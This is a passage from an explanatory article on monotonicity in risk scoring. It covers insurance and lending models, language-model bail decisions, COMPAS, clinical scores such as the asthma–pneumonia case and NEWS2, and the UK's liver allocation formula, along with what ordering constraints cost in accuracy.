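| Penalties | Error on new policies, compared with the unconstrained network |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity only | lower |
| Smoothness and monotonicity | slightly higher |

Smoothing was the main reason for the higher error. It also made the bonus-malus curve much flatter, partly because few drivers had the worst scores. Drivers with bad records would therefore pay a smaller surcharge than under the unconstrained network, which an insurer may not want.

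Richman and Wüthrich chose the strength of the penalties by inspecting plots, and warn that badly chosen values don't guarantee either property. In a simulation, they also forced the output to rise with an input whose true effect went up and down. The output did rise as required, but the network's error increased substantially. The model in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) needs less computation because it smooths only the separate curves of single inputs.

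### A penalty that can miss a reversal

A penalty can also measure the wrong thing. In *DIM*, Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025) fit a straight line for each ordered input to a network's predictions in a batch of cases, then sort the cases by prediction. They add a penalty wherever the prediction rises by less than the line does from one case to the next.

This doesn't hold the other inputs fixed, so a difference in income could affect the penalty for missed payments. Even with a single input, the published formula can give the wrong answer. Here are two invented sets of predictions that should rise with the input:

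| Predictions for inputs 0, 1 and 2 | In the right order? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | yes | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 0 | no | 0 |

The first set of predictions gets a penalty because it curves. The second gets none because its predictions lie exactly on the fitted line, even though that line slopes downwards. A user would need to add a check that the line slopes the right way.

Salim and colleagues tested DIM on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of places in Chicago, using four network designs and five ordered inputs. They say the mean squared error fell in all 20 combinations, but their table shows it rising in one. The mean absolute error rose in eight.

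The table also reports the best of five penalty strengths for each combination, which favours DIM over the single network without a penalty. The strength greatly affects the squared error, which for one network was 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 at a strength of 0.2 and 21.0 at 0.4. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether DIM reduced violations.

### What an auditor can conclude

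An auditor who asks whether a network respects an ordering may receive any of three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty of zero in training | no wrong slopes at the sampled points, if the formula is right | all other points |
| A certificate | no violation by this network in the stated range | inputs outside the range, and any later version |
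| Monotone by construction | no violation by any network of this design | whether the code follows the design |

If a network was trained with a penalty but has not been proved monotonic, the auditor should test it on fresh points, ideally drawn from real applications. If none of 10,000 independent points has a negative slope, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the 3/N rule, that fewer than about 0.03% of points drawn the same way have one.

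A certificate is stronger evidence of monotonicity than a low penalty in training, and the auditor can check it by running the solver again on the stored weights. The solver allows small rounding errors, so a minimum slope of exactly zero is less reassuring than one slightly above zero. If the solver runs out of time, the auditor still doesn't know whether the network is monotone. If it finds a violation, the auditor can confirm it by running the network on the two cases that show it.

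The difference between a certificate and a guarantee by construction matters most when the model changes. A bank that retrains its network every month needs a new certificate each time, and another if it rounds the weights to make the network run faster. A network constrained to have non-negative weights stays monotone through both changes, because rounding doesn't make a positive weight negative.

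## Bail, sentencing and reoffending scores

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, to decide on bail for 1,560 real defendants. In a few cases, it refused bail but granted it when the same defendant's record was worse.

The defendants came from data that the news organisation ProPublica collected in Broward County, Florida, to investigate the COMPAS score. Each prompt gave the person's sex, age, current charge, prior convictions and juvenile charges. The researchers wrote ten altered records for each defendant, five worse and five better. Each altered record changed one or two of four items: the current charge (felony or misdemeanour), the number of prior crimes, and the numbers of juvenile felonies and misdemeanours. If the model had refused bail on the original record, only the five worse records could reveal a violation, because the model could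 reasonably give either answer on a better record.

The prompt asked for yes or no, but the model sometimes answered "undecided". The researchers also counted it as a violation when a worse record changed the answer from refusal to "undecided". They ran the test at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
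| All violations | 78 (5.0%) | 21 (1.35%) |
| Refused on the original record, granted on a worse one | 3 | 1 |
| Granted on the original record, refused on a better one | 7 | 1 |

So the 5% figure consists mostly of moves involving "undecided", and outright reversals make up only 0.6%. It is unclear why more randomness went with fewer violations. Some of the 78 may be noise. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions (2025)* found that three later models gave inconsistent answers to 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of 500 legal questions when asked again.

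Fluri and colleagues asked about bail rather than reoffending because monotonicity is a safer assumption for bail. Granting someone bail because of an extra crime is plainly unfair, but the true chance of reoffending could conceivably fall after some number of crimes. They also tried asking about reoffending and found similar inconsistencies.

They attribute the low rate to the small number of inputs, since a model with only a few facts to consider can follow a simple rule, which is usually consistent. The same model did much worse at forecasting quantities that can move in only one direction, such as a world record, with serious violations on 42% of questions. In a separate test on longer legal texts, a small language model predicted whether the facts of a case showed a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. When it had predicted no breach, rewording the one fact it weighted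 most changed the prediction half the time. A low violation rate on seven facts in a fixed template is therefore weak evidence that a model would be consistent on full case files.

### Newer language models

GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the bail test on a current model. A repeat would take only 17,160 prompts, and the result would be of practical interest because researchers in India have already used language models to predict bail outcomes, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

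The closest later test is Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, which had two models sentence invented defendants under Polish law for stealing goods worth 1,000 to 10,000 złoty. Mixtral's sentences showed no significant relationship with the value stolen. LLaMA 2's average sentence reportedly rose with the value stolen, from 5.28 to 5.90 months, but the paper gives the same averages, correlation and p-values for the effect of having more children, so one set of results is probably a copying error. The test also compared group averages, which can rise even if many individual pairs of cases are in the wrong order. Both models date from 2023. The paper is inconsistent about the law, since its abstract says that the value stolen should not affect the sentence, while its conclusion calls the value legally relevant.

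Other studies measure how much sentences vary for the same case. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gave two fictional cases to GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were. But low variation does not establish monotonicity, because a model that always gave eight years for the lesser crime and six for the worse one would show no variation.

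Several researchers have tested whether facts that shouldn't matter influence models' decisions. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) varied the prestige of an expert witness's university. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), 9 of 25 case details in one category had a statistically significant effect on the sentences given by GLM 4, a Chinese model. Chance alone would produce two or three at the threshold used. These tests are stricter than monotonicity tests because an irrelevant fact must neither raise nor lower a sentence, but they cover different facts.

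In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), gpt-4o-mini judged which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend, and its one-sentence explanations relied mostly on past arrests and convictions. This indirectly suggests that it would usually rank a defendant with a longer record as more likely to reoffend, although a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Its judgements added nothing to what the ordinary data already predicted.

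The group behind the bail test has since concentrated on forecasting. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) found that more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to pass some consistency checks, the forecasts did no better on other checks and became no more accurate. So training a model to pass the bail test won't necessarily help it pass a test on sentence length.

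### Points that anyone can add up

Many courts use tools simple enough to score by hand. One is the Public Safety Assessment, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed for decisions about release before trial. It scores the risk of a new arrest as follows:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 23 or older: 0; 22 or younger: 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | no: 0; yes: 3 |
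| Prior misdemeanour conviction | no: 0; yes: 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | no: 0; yes: 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | none: 0; one or two: 1; three or more: 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | none: 0; one: 1; two or more: 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | no: 0; yes: 2 |

A fixed table converts the total into a score from 1 to 6, and the score never falls as the total rises. As with a lender's scorecard, a reader can confirm individual monotonicity just by reading along the rows.

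The tool satisfies weak pairwise monotonicity between felonies and misdemeanours but violates the strong form, because it records whether a defendant has a conviction of each kind, not how many. A defendant with one felony conviction and one misdemeanour conviction gets 2 points for them. If the misdemeanour had been a second felony, the defendant would get only 1 point, assuming that neither crime was violent and the other factors stayed the same.

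Machine learning can produce rules that are just as short. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, give one that predicts a new arrest for three groups: men aged 19 or 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. More prior offences never change the prediction from "arrest" to "no arrest". But the rule isn't monotonic in age, because it predicts an arrest for a man of 19 with no record but not for a man of 18 or 21 with no record. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend this rule, but they point out that people can criticise it because they can see it.

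### Reconstructing COMPAS

Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS in this way, because its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. COMPAS remains in use. For example, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* evaluates the tool at a jail in New Mexico.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum. A higher age and a higher age at first arrest lower it, while a history of violence, a history of noncompliance (such as breaking probation) and problems with education or work raise it. If that is accurate, whether the score rises or falls with a given answer depends only on the signs of the weights and on how the company turns questionnaire answers into these components.

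In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to recover the formula from the Broward County scores:

1. Find the lowest score at each age. The people with these scores should be those with a first arrest and nothing else against them, so this floor shows the contribution of age.
2. Subtract the floor from everyone's score.
3. Check whether the remainder rises with the person's criminal record.

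The floor fell more and more slowly with age, whereas the guide implied a straight line. Each extra year lowered the violence score by 0.205 up to about age 22, by 0.07 up to about 35, by 0.04 up to about 48 and by 0.026 after that. For the general reoffending score, the remainder had no clear relationship with the number of prior charges, and flexible machine learning models predicted it poorly from the criminal record.

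This method can't show whether a longer criminal record ever lowers a COMPAS score, because it assumes that it never does. If that assumption were wrong, the people with the lowest scores at each age might not be those with clean records, and those scores would no longer isolate the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues also listed people with serious records who had low violence scores on a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Four of them are below.

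| Prior arrests | Prior charges | Charges included | Violence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | first-degree murder | 2 |
| 7 | 28 | 11 counts of robbery with a deadly weapon | 1 |
| 9 | 15 | attempted first-degree murder | 1 |
| 22 | 40 | attempted armed robbery, battery on police officers | 1 |

In a 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues wrote that such scores "should be impossible" unless someone had entered the inputs incorrectly or left them out. Such errors are plausible. The violence score uses up to 26 questionnaire items, so if each answer independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 23% of people would have at least one error. One prisoner noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after he was refused parole, and he couldn't show that it had changed his score because the formula was secret. Simple tools are also vulnerable to input errors. In California, a mistyped criminal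 history led to the release of a man who then killed a bystander.

COMPAS ignores the current charge by design, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier crimes received the lowest score. Northpointe also replied that COMPAS counts arrests rather than charges, so the 28 charges in the table become 7 arrests. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between scores and criminal history. They think cleaner data might reveal the link fully.

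The scores could also be correct and monotonic if COMPAS gives much more weight to age than to criminal record. On the reconstructed curve, being 60 instead of 20 lowers the violence score by about 2.1 points before conversion to the 10-point scale. A 60-year-old whose record added 2 points would still score below a 20-year-old with a clean record. Many people would object to that, but it doesn't violate monotonicity, because the two differ in age as well as record. The preprint dismisses this possibility too quickly, given its finding that criminal history seems to matter little.

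None of these cases demonstrates a true violation, though one remains possible. To find one, a tester would have to run COMPAS twice on the same person, changing only the criminal record. Northpointe says every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and scoring logic. If so, a court or corrections department could run this test even though outside researchers can't.

### Felonies, misdemeanours and three other fields

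Models that researchers train themselves are easier to examine. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared ordinary additive models with Chen and Ye's monotone version in four fields. On the Broward County data, Chen and Zhang required predicted reoffending to rise with juvenile charges, adult charges and the seriousness of the current charge, and juvenile felonies to count for at least as much as juvenile misdemeanours.

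| Prediction | AUC, unconstrained | AUC, monotone | Fault in the unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.715 | 0.717 | misdemeanours count for much more than felonies |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.889 | 0.889 | better first-year law grades can lower the prediction |
| Death within a year of lung surgery | 0.648 | 0.662 | a cough counts for more than coughing up blood |
| Default on a home-equity credit line | 0.800 | 0.801 | recent late payments are in the wrong order |

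The surgery result deserves little weight. The test set had only 16 deaths, and the two additive models each predicted eight deaths and got all eight wrong. Chen and Zhang also chose the medical orderings themselves and say they aren't doctors.

The paper attributes the fault in the reoffending model to thin data. Few defendants have more than one juvenile charge of either kind, and the second and third seem to add less risk than the first, so chance can easily reverse the expected rise in risk. In the raw data, the reoffending rate drops sharply between two and three juvenile misdemeanours. A simulation supports this explanation. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers generated 10,000 cases from a formula that respected all the orderings, then checked whether the averages did too. The averages broke the two individual orderings in 5.4% and 21.6% of the runs, and the pairwise ordering in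 69.2%.

An apparent reversal between felonies and misdemeanours is therefore weak evidence that misdemeanours are the stronger warning sign. The simulation doesn't show that felonies are the stronger sign either, because its formula assumed an order.

### What courts and statutes require

US law on risk scores deals mainly with disclosure, permitted uses and validation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports that include the score must warn that COMPAS's developer has not disclosed how it weighs the factors, and must mention doubts about the tool's treatment of minority defendants. The ruling does not require anyone to check that a longer criminal record never lowers the score.

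A 2019 Idaho statute opens the data and records behind pretrial tools to public inspection, auditing and testing. It also lets defendants see how their own scores were calculated and rules out trade-secret claims. Anyone could use these rights to look for monotonicity violations, but the statute doesn't specify which orderings a tool's scores must follow.

Struniawski and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats systems that assist judicial decisions as high-risk. The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Its general requirements on accuracy and oversight could support a test for monotonicity violations, as they could in lending, but they don't mention one.

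The US federal sentencing guidelines come closest to a legal ordering. Their main table recommends a range of months for each combination of offence level and criminal history category, and the range never falls as either rises. But the guidelines are advisory, and they apply to sentences rather than predictions of reoffending.

Legal scholars have focused on who chooses the inputs and which ones are acceptable. Eaglin argues that developers make choices about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment "in the absence of law". Deciding which inputs should move the score in only one direction is the same kind of choice. Karp (2023) argues that the First Amendment bars courts from considering a defendant's abstract beliefs at sentencing. If so, the law would exclude those beliefs as an input whether they raised or lowered the score.

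### When arrests reflect policing

A common objection is that a score can always rise with prior arrests and still be unjust, because arrests depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. Suppose one in ten offences leads to an arrest in one neighbourhood and six in ten in another. Someone who commits ten offences in the first will be arrested once on average, while someone who commits five in the second will be arrested three times. All else equal, the score rates the second person as the greater risk, and it still passes any test of monotonicity in arrests.

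Black defendants in the Broward County data tended to be younger when assessed, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, and Rudin and colleagues say that African-Americans tend to have longer criminal histories. A score that rises with arrests and falls with age will therefore tend to be higher for Black defendants, even if race is not an input.

The usual reply is that monotonicity is a minimum condition, and that violating it does not correct for uneven policing. A model that lowers the risk score at the third arrest helps people with exactly three arrests, wherever they live, and leaves people with two worse off than they should be.

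A monotonicity requirement does not force a court to rely on arrests, because a model that ignores them also satisfies it. A court that distrusts arrest counts can use convictions instead and require monotonicity in those. Rudin and colleagues consider convictions a better measure, but convictions also depend on whom the police arrest, so this would reduce the problem without removing it.

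## Triage and clinical risk scores

Hospital records have a similar weakness to arrest records, because they reflect what doctors did as well as how ill patients were. If an illness prompts fast, effective treatment, patients who have it may die less often than others. A model trained on those records will then predict a lower risk of death for patients with that illness.

### Asthma and pneumonia

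*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients, which is cheaper and also safer for them. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

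Another method produced rules that people could read, one of which predicted that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides on the case, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

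The rule was therefore an accurate prediction, but it answered the wrong question for a hospital deciding whom to admit:

- The model estimates the chance of death for a patient with asthma who gets the usual care.
- The hospital needs the chance of death for the same patient if it sends them home.

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home (both numbers are invented). A hospital that admits only patients with a predicted risk of at least 8% would send the asthma patients home, and their death rate would rise from 5% to 25%. Better data on how many would die without intensive care are hard to get, because withholding care to find out would be unethical.

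Whether asthma should lower the predicted risk therefore depends on the model's purpose. According to Caruana (2022), the original model is correct for a health insurer, which needs to predict patients' outcomes under the care they actually get. It needs repair before it can guide treatment.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and in line with its intended use. This standard is general, but it gives the maker of an admission tool a reason to check the direction of the asthma effect as well as the tool's accuracy on past patients. The EU's AI Act classifies triage systems for emergency patients as high-risk, so they must meet the same general requirements as credit scoring systems.

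The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew they might fix this by removing asthma as an input or leaving asthma patients out of the training data, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network could have learned to predict lower risk for them. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

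Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten two-input terms on one of the project's data sets. The data set covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and two less readable methods based on many trees (0.846 and 0.849). Its curves showed the asthma effect again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two effects that had not been found in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these as well.

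A monotonicity constraint would stop asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but it wouldn't make the model predict the risk patients would face at home. Because asthma is associated with lower risk in the data, the constrained model that fits best will usually give asthma no effect, and related inputs such as wheezing may take on part of the effect asthma had before. The model would then rate a patient with asthma the same as an otherwise identical patient without it, although the patient with asthma is probably in much more danger if untreated.

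### Treatments that start at a threshold

The same reversal can occur within a single laboratory test, because doctors often start a treatment when a result passes a round number. Here is an invented example with four equally large groups of patients and a treatment that halves the risk of death:

| Test result | Risk without treatment | Do doctors treat? | Risk in the records | Risk after a monotone constraint |
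|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | no | 8% | 8% |
| Raised | 12% | no | 12% | 10% |
| High | 16% | yes | 8% | 10% |
| Very high | 20% | yes | 10% | 10% |

If a hospital could treat only one group and relied on the records, it would choose patients with raised results and save 6 in every 100, whereas treating those with very high results would save 10. The constraint removes the violation by pooling the last three groups, but a hospital using the constrained model would have no reason to prefer the sickest group.

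In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for such reversals in real data. They fitted additive models to three sets of intensive-care records that a single hospital system collected over about three decades. In all three, the risk of death increased as blood sodium rose above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, then began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The fall coincided with greater use of water and electrolyte replacement.

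Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the newest records, which cover 76,540 hospital stays, risk was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and much lower above 5. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The reversal was stronger than in the previous set of records, perhaps because treatment had improved. APACHE II, an intensive care points score, never lowers the risk as creatinine rises, so it misses the drop seen in the newer records.

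Lengerich and colleagues suggest that dialysis might help more patients with moderately high creatinine, but say that only prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, could establish the cause. Patients with very high creatinine may differ in other ways, for instance because some have been on dialysis for years and are fairly stable. Caruana and colleagues describe a similar case in a hospital readmission model. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it, because many of these patients were receiving regular dialysis.

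These patterns don't depend on one type of additive model. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) uses small neural networks to produce the curves. The model's predicted risk of death in intensive care rose with high blood pressure but dropped a little after 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start stronger treatments at those levels. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with AIDS than for patients without it.

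### When both extremes are dangerous

A curve that changes direction isn't always a sign of treatment. Breathing rate, pulse and temperature all have a healthy middle, so the expected ordering runs by distance from normal. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, builds this into its points:

| Points | Breaths per minute | Pulse (beats per minute) |
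|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 or fewer | 40 or fewer |
| 1 | 9–11 | 41–50 |
| 0 | 12–20 | 51–90 |
| 1 | – | 91–110 |
| 2 | 21–24 | 111–130 |
| 3 | 25 or more | 131 or more |

On each side of the normal range, the points never fall as the reading moves further away. This ordering doesn't determine which of two patients on opposite sides should score higher, so the sides don't have to match. For example, breathing slightly too fast scores 2 points and breathing slightly too slowly scores 1.

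NEWS2 also partly corrects for treatment by adding 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Under the standard scale, a patient with an oxygen saturation of 93% on ordinary air scores 2. If extra oxygen raises the saturation to 96%, the 2 points for receiving oxygen replace the 2 points for low saturation, so the score stays the same. But a patient who starts at 91% scores 3, and the same rise to 96% on extra oxygen would lower the score to 2.

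Lengerich and colleagues treat a peak in the middle of a risk curve as suspicious, because it suggests that treatment has lowered the risk at higher values. Their search reports only peaks, since a valley usually marks a healthy range. In the pneumonia data, the creatinine curve has a valley at about 1 mg/dL and a peak at about 3.5 mg/dL. The unimodality constraint described earlier, which allows a single lowest point, would keep the valley and remove the peak.

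Codes for missing values can also make this kind of ordering wrong, as they can in the FICO data. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, which means it was normal or not measured. No recorded values fall between 40 and 120. A model that applied the ordering to this column would have to rate patients coded 0 at least as risky as otherwise identical patients with a heart rate of 20.

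### Redrawing curves by hand

Clinicians can also correct an additive model directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, an editor built for this purpose. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or make it monotone. To make it monotone, the editor pools neighbouring values, as lenders do with the bands of a scorecard. Users can edit each part of a curve separately, so they can require risk to fall on one side of a healthy range and rise on the other.

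A physician on the team used the editor on a model that predicted sepsis treatment in children, trained on data from 26,564 patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. These are some of the changes:

| Input | What the model had learned | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | a bump in risk at about 96°F | a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Temperature | a dip from 103 to 104°F | flattened |
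| Temperature | several dips from about 104 to 105.5°F | made monotone |
| Breathing rate | lower risk at more than 21 breaths below normal for the child's age | flattened |
| Breathing rate | ups and downs from 7 to 40 breaths above normal | made monotone |
| Systolic blood pressure | falling risk at more than 15 mmHg below normal | kept at the level for 15 below |

For fast breathing, a straight line would also have removed the curve's ups and downs, but erased a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. Pooling kept most of the plateau because it changes the curve as little as possible.

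The physician worried most that a child could die because a reading happened to fall in one of the dips. For sepsis, the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

The sepsis model was trained on whether children received treatment, although the paper describes its curves as the risk of dying. A dip at 103°F may therefore show that doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. Even after the dip is flattened, the rest of the curve still reflects doctors' past decisions.

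The team also removed the asthma effect from the pneumonia model, so the model now gives patients with asthma an average risk. They called this conservative because the true risk may be higher. They also removed a drop in risk after age 100. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample, disproportionately women, who tend to live longer. It produced two more false alarms, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points.

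An edit that affects only a few patients barely changes overall accuracy, so users can't detect a bad edit from that figure. GAM Changer therefore also shows accuracy for just the affected patients and the characteristics they share. It records every edit, lets users undo it and requires them to confirm all changes before saving. Wang and colleagues warn that users could still overfit the model, introduce harmful bias or manipulate predictions on purpose, and they call for guidelines on editing. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance.

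Experts may also disagree about what needs correcting. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model in which applicants' predicted chance of repaying rose as their debt grew from 0% to 3% of income. Five thought the pattern made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed it anyway, one of them so that the model wouldn't penalize people for having no debt.

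### The UK's score for offering livers

In 2018 the UK began to offer most donated livers through a national formula, the Transplant Benefit Score. As Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers had previously gone to transplant centres by region, and then to patients by need. NHS Blood and Transplant, or NHSBT, which runs the scheme, defines the score as

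predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival on the waiting list,

with both predictions covering only the next five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on simulated patients with chronic liver disease in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Adding liver cancer lowered a patient's chance of being offered a liver, because the formula predicted longer survival without a transplant. Predicted survival typically rose by a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

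The part of the formula that predicts survival without a transplant violates individual monotonicity, because having cancer lengthens a patient's predicted survival when it should not. A lower overall score for cancer patients would not necessarily be a fault, since the score measures the benefit of a transplant, and cancer that returns afterwards reduces that benefit.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the likely cause in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each based on different data. Adding a cancer diagnosis therefore switched the patient to another formula, much as reaching a certain age can move a borrower to another scorecard. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Anyone could read the weights in each model, but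 the violation appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models.

In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely allocated a liver to a cancer patient. Cancer patients were also 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they died or became too ill.

NHSBT updated the formula's estimates on October 4, 2022. To choose them, it simulated several versions and compared the share of cancer patients among those ranked first with their share of the waiting list, which was 21%. It rejected versions that ranked too few or too many cancer patients first, then compared deaths and years of life under the remaining versions. Comparing group shares doesn't show whether adding cancer to an individual patient's data still lengthens their predicted survival, but repeating the test by Attia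 and colleagues on the new formula would.

Younger patients also rank lower than equally ill older ones, for a different reason. These are median figures from a model based on patients at Scotland's transplant unit:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, a score based on blood tests) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
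| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Most of the difference comes from survival without a transplant. Survival with one differs little because the formula ignores everything after five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 extra years and the older one 11. With the five-year cap, the gains become 2 and 4 years, so the older patient gets the liver.

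The cap does not violate monotonicity. If T is survival in years with a transplant and L is survival without one, the capped score is min(T, 5) − min(L, 5). It never falls as T rises and never rises as L rises. Once T exceeds five years, further increases don't change the score, which the definition of monotonicity allows. The score would therefore pass a monotonicity test on either quantity, even though the cap can reverse the order of patients who differ in both. A patient group warned about this in 2015, before the scheme began. The developers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones.

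Whether younger patients should rank higher depends on the aim. NHSBT says it wanted the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. Minimising deaths on the waiting list can favour older patients if they would die sooner without a transplant. A measure of survival from registration should include the decades that the cap leaves out.

A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 by other routes. Those numbers disprove the specialist's claim but don't show that the score ranks younger patients fairly. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures showing that younger patients waited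 an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

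## What the constraint costs in accuracy

Forcing a model to respect an ordering can make its predictions better or worse, depending mainly on whether the ordering is true and how much training data the model has.

### When the ordering is true

Suppose risk rises with missed payments, but chance errors put some of a model's estimates in the wrong order. The projection is the correctly ordered set of values closest to those estimates, measured by squared differences. Pooling the bands of a scorecard is one way to compute it. If the true risks follow the ordering, the projection never has a larger total squared error than the original estimates.

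The proof is short. Call the estimates g, the true risks m and the projection p, and think of each as a point. The average of two correctly ordered sets of values is also correctly ordered, so the same goes for every point on the straight line from p to m. Since p is the closest such point to g, a small step from p towards m can't reduce the distance to g. The angle at p between the lines to g and m is therefore at least 90 degrees, which gives

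|g − m|² ≥ |g − p|² + |p − m|².

So the squared error falls by at least |g − p|², the squared size of the correction.

For example, suppose two groups of borrowers are the same size, one with one missed payment, like Ruth, and the other with two, like Colin. Their true PDs are 7% and 9%, but a model estimates 12% and 9%. Projection gives both groups 10.5%, which reduces the total squared error from 25 to 14.5. The guarantee covers only this total, so the estimate for a single group can get worse. The estimate for Colin's group was exactly right and is now 1.5 points too high.

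It doesn't cover AUC either. In this invented example, the true risk rises with loan size, but the model badly overestimates the risk of a few small loans:

| Loan size | Borrowers | True PD | Estimate | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 3% | 20% | 5.2% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 5.2% |
| Large | 1,000 | 6% | 5% | 5.2% |

The average squared error falls from 14.2 to 1.2. But everyone now has the same estimate, so the AUC drops from 0.54 to 0.50.

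Constraining a boosted-tree model changes its splits from the first tree onwards, so the constrained model is also not the projection of the unconstrained one. The theorem explains why a true ordering can improve predictions, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement in any particular model.

### When the ordering is false

If the true relationship changes direction, more data cannot remove the error the constraint causes. Suppose the true probability of default is 12% for people who hardly use their credit, 8% for moderate users and 20% for those near their limits, and the three groups are equally large. The closest estimates that never fall as credit use rises are 10%, 10% and 20%. Their average squared error is 2.7 squared percentage points, the lowest any constrained model can achieve. An unconstrained model can get closer to the true values if it has enough data.

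With little data, the false ordering can still help. If each group has 80 borrowers, the observed default rate in the first group typically misses the true rate by about 3.6 points. With fewer than roughly 80 borrowers per group, pooling the first two groups whenever the ordering requires it gives a smaller error on average than using the raw rates. As the data grow, this advantage disappears and the error from the false ordering remains. A true ordering also helps less with more data, because an unconstrained model increasingly learns the right order.

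### A ceiling on the cost

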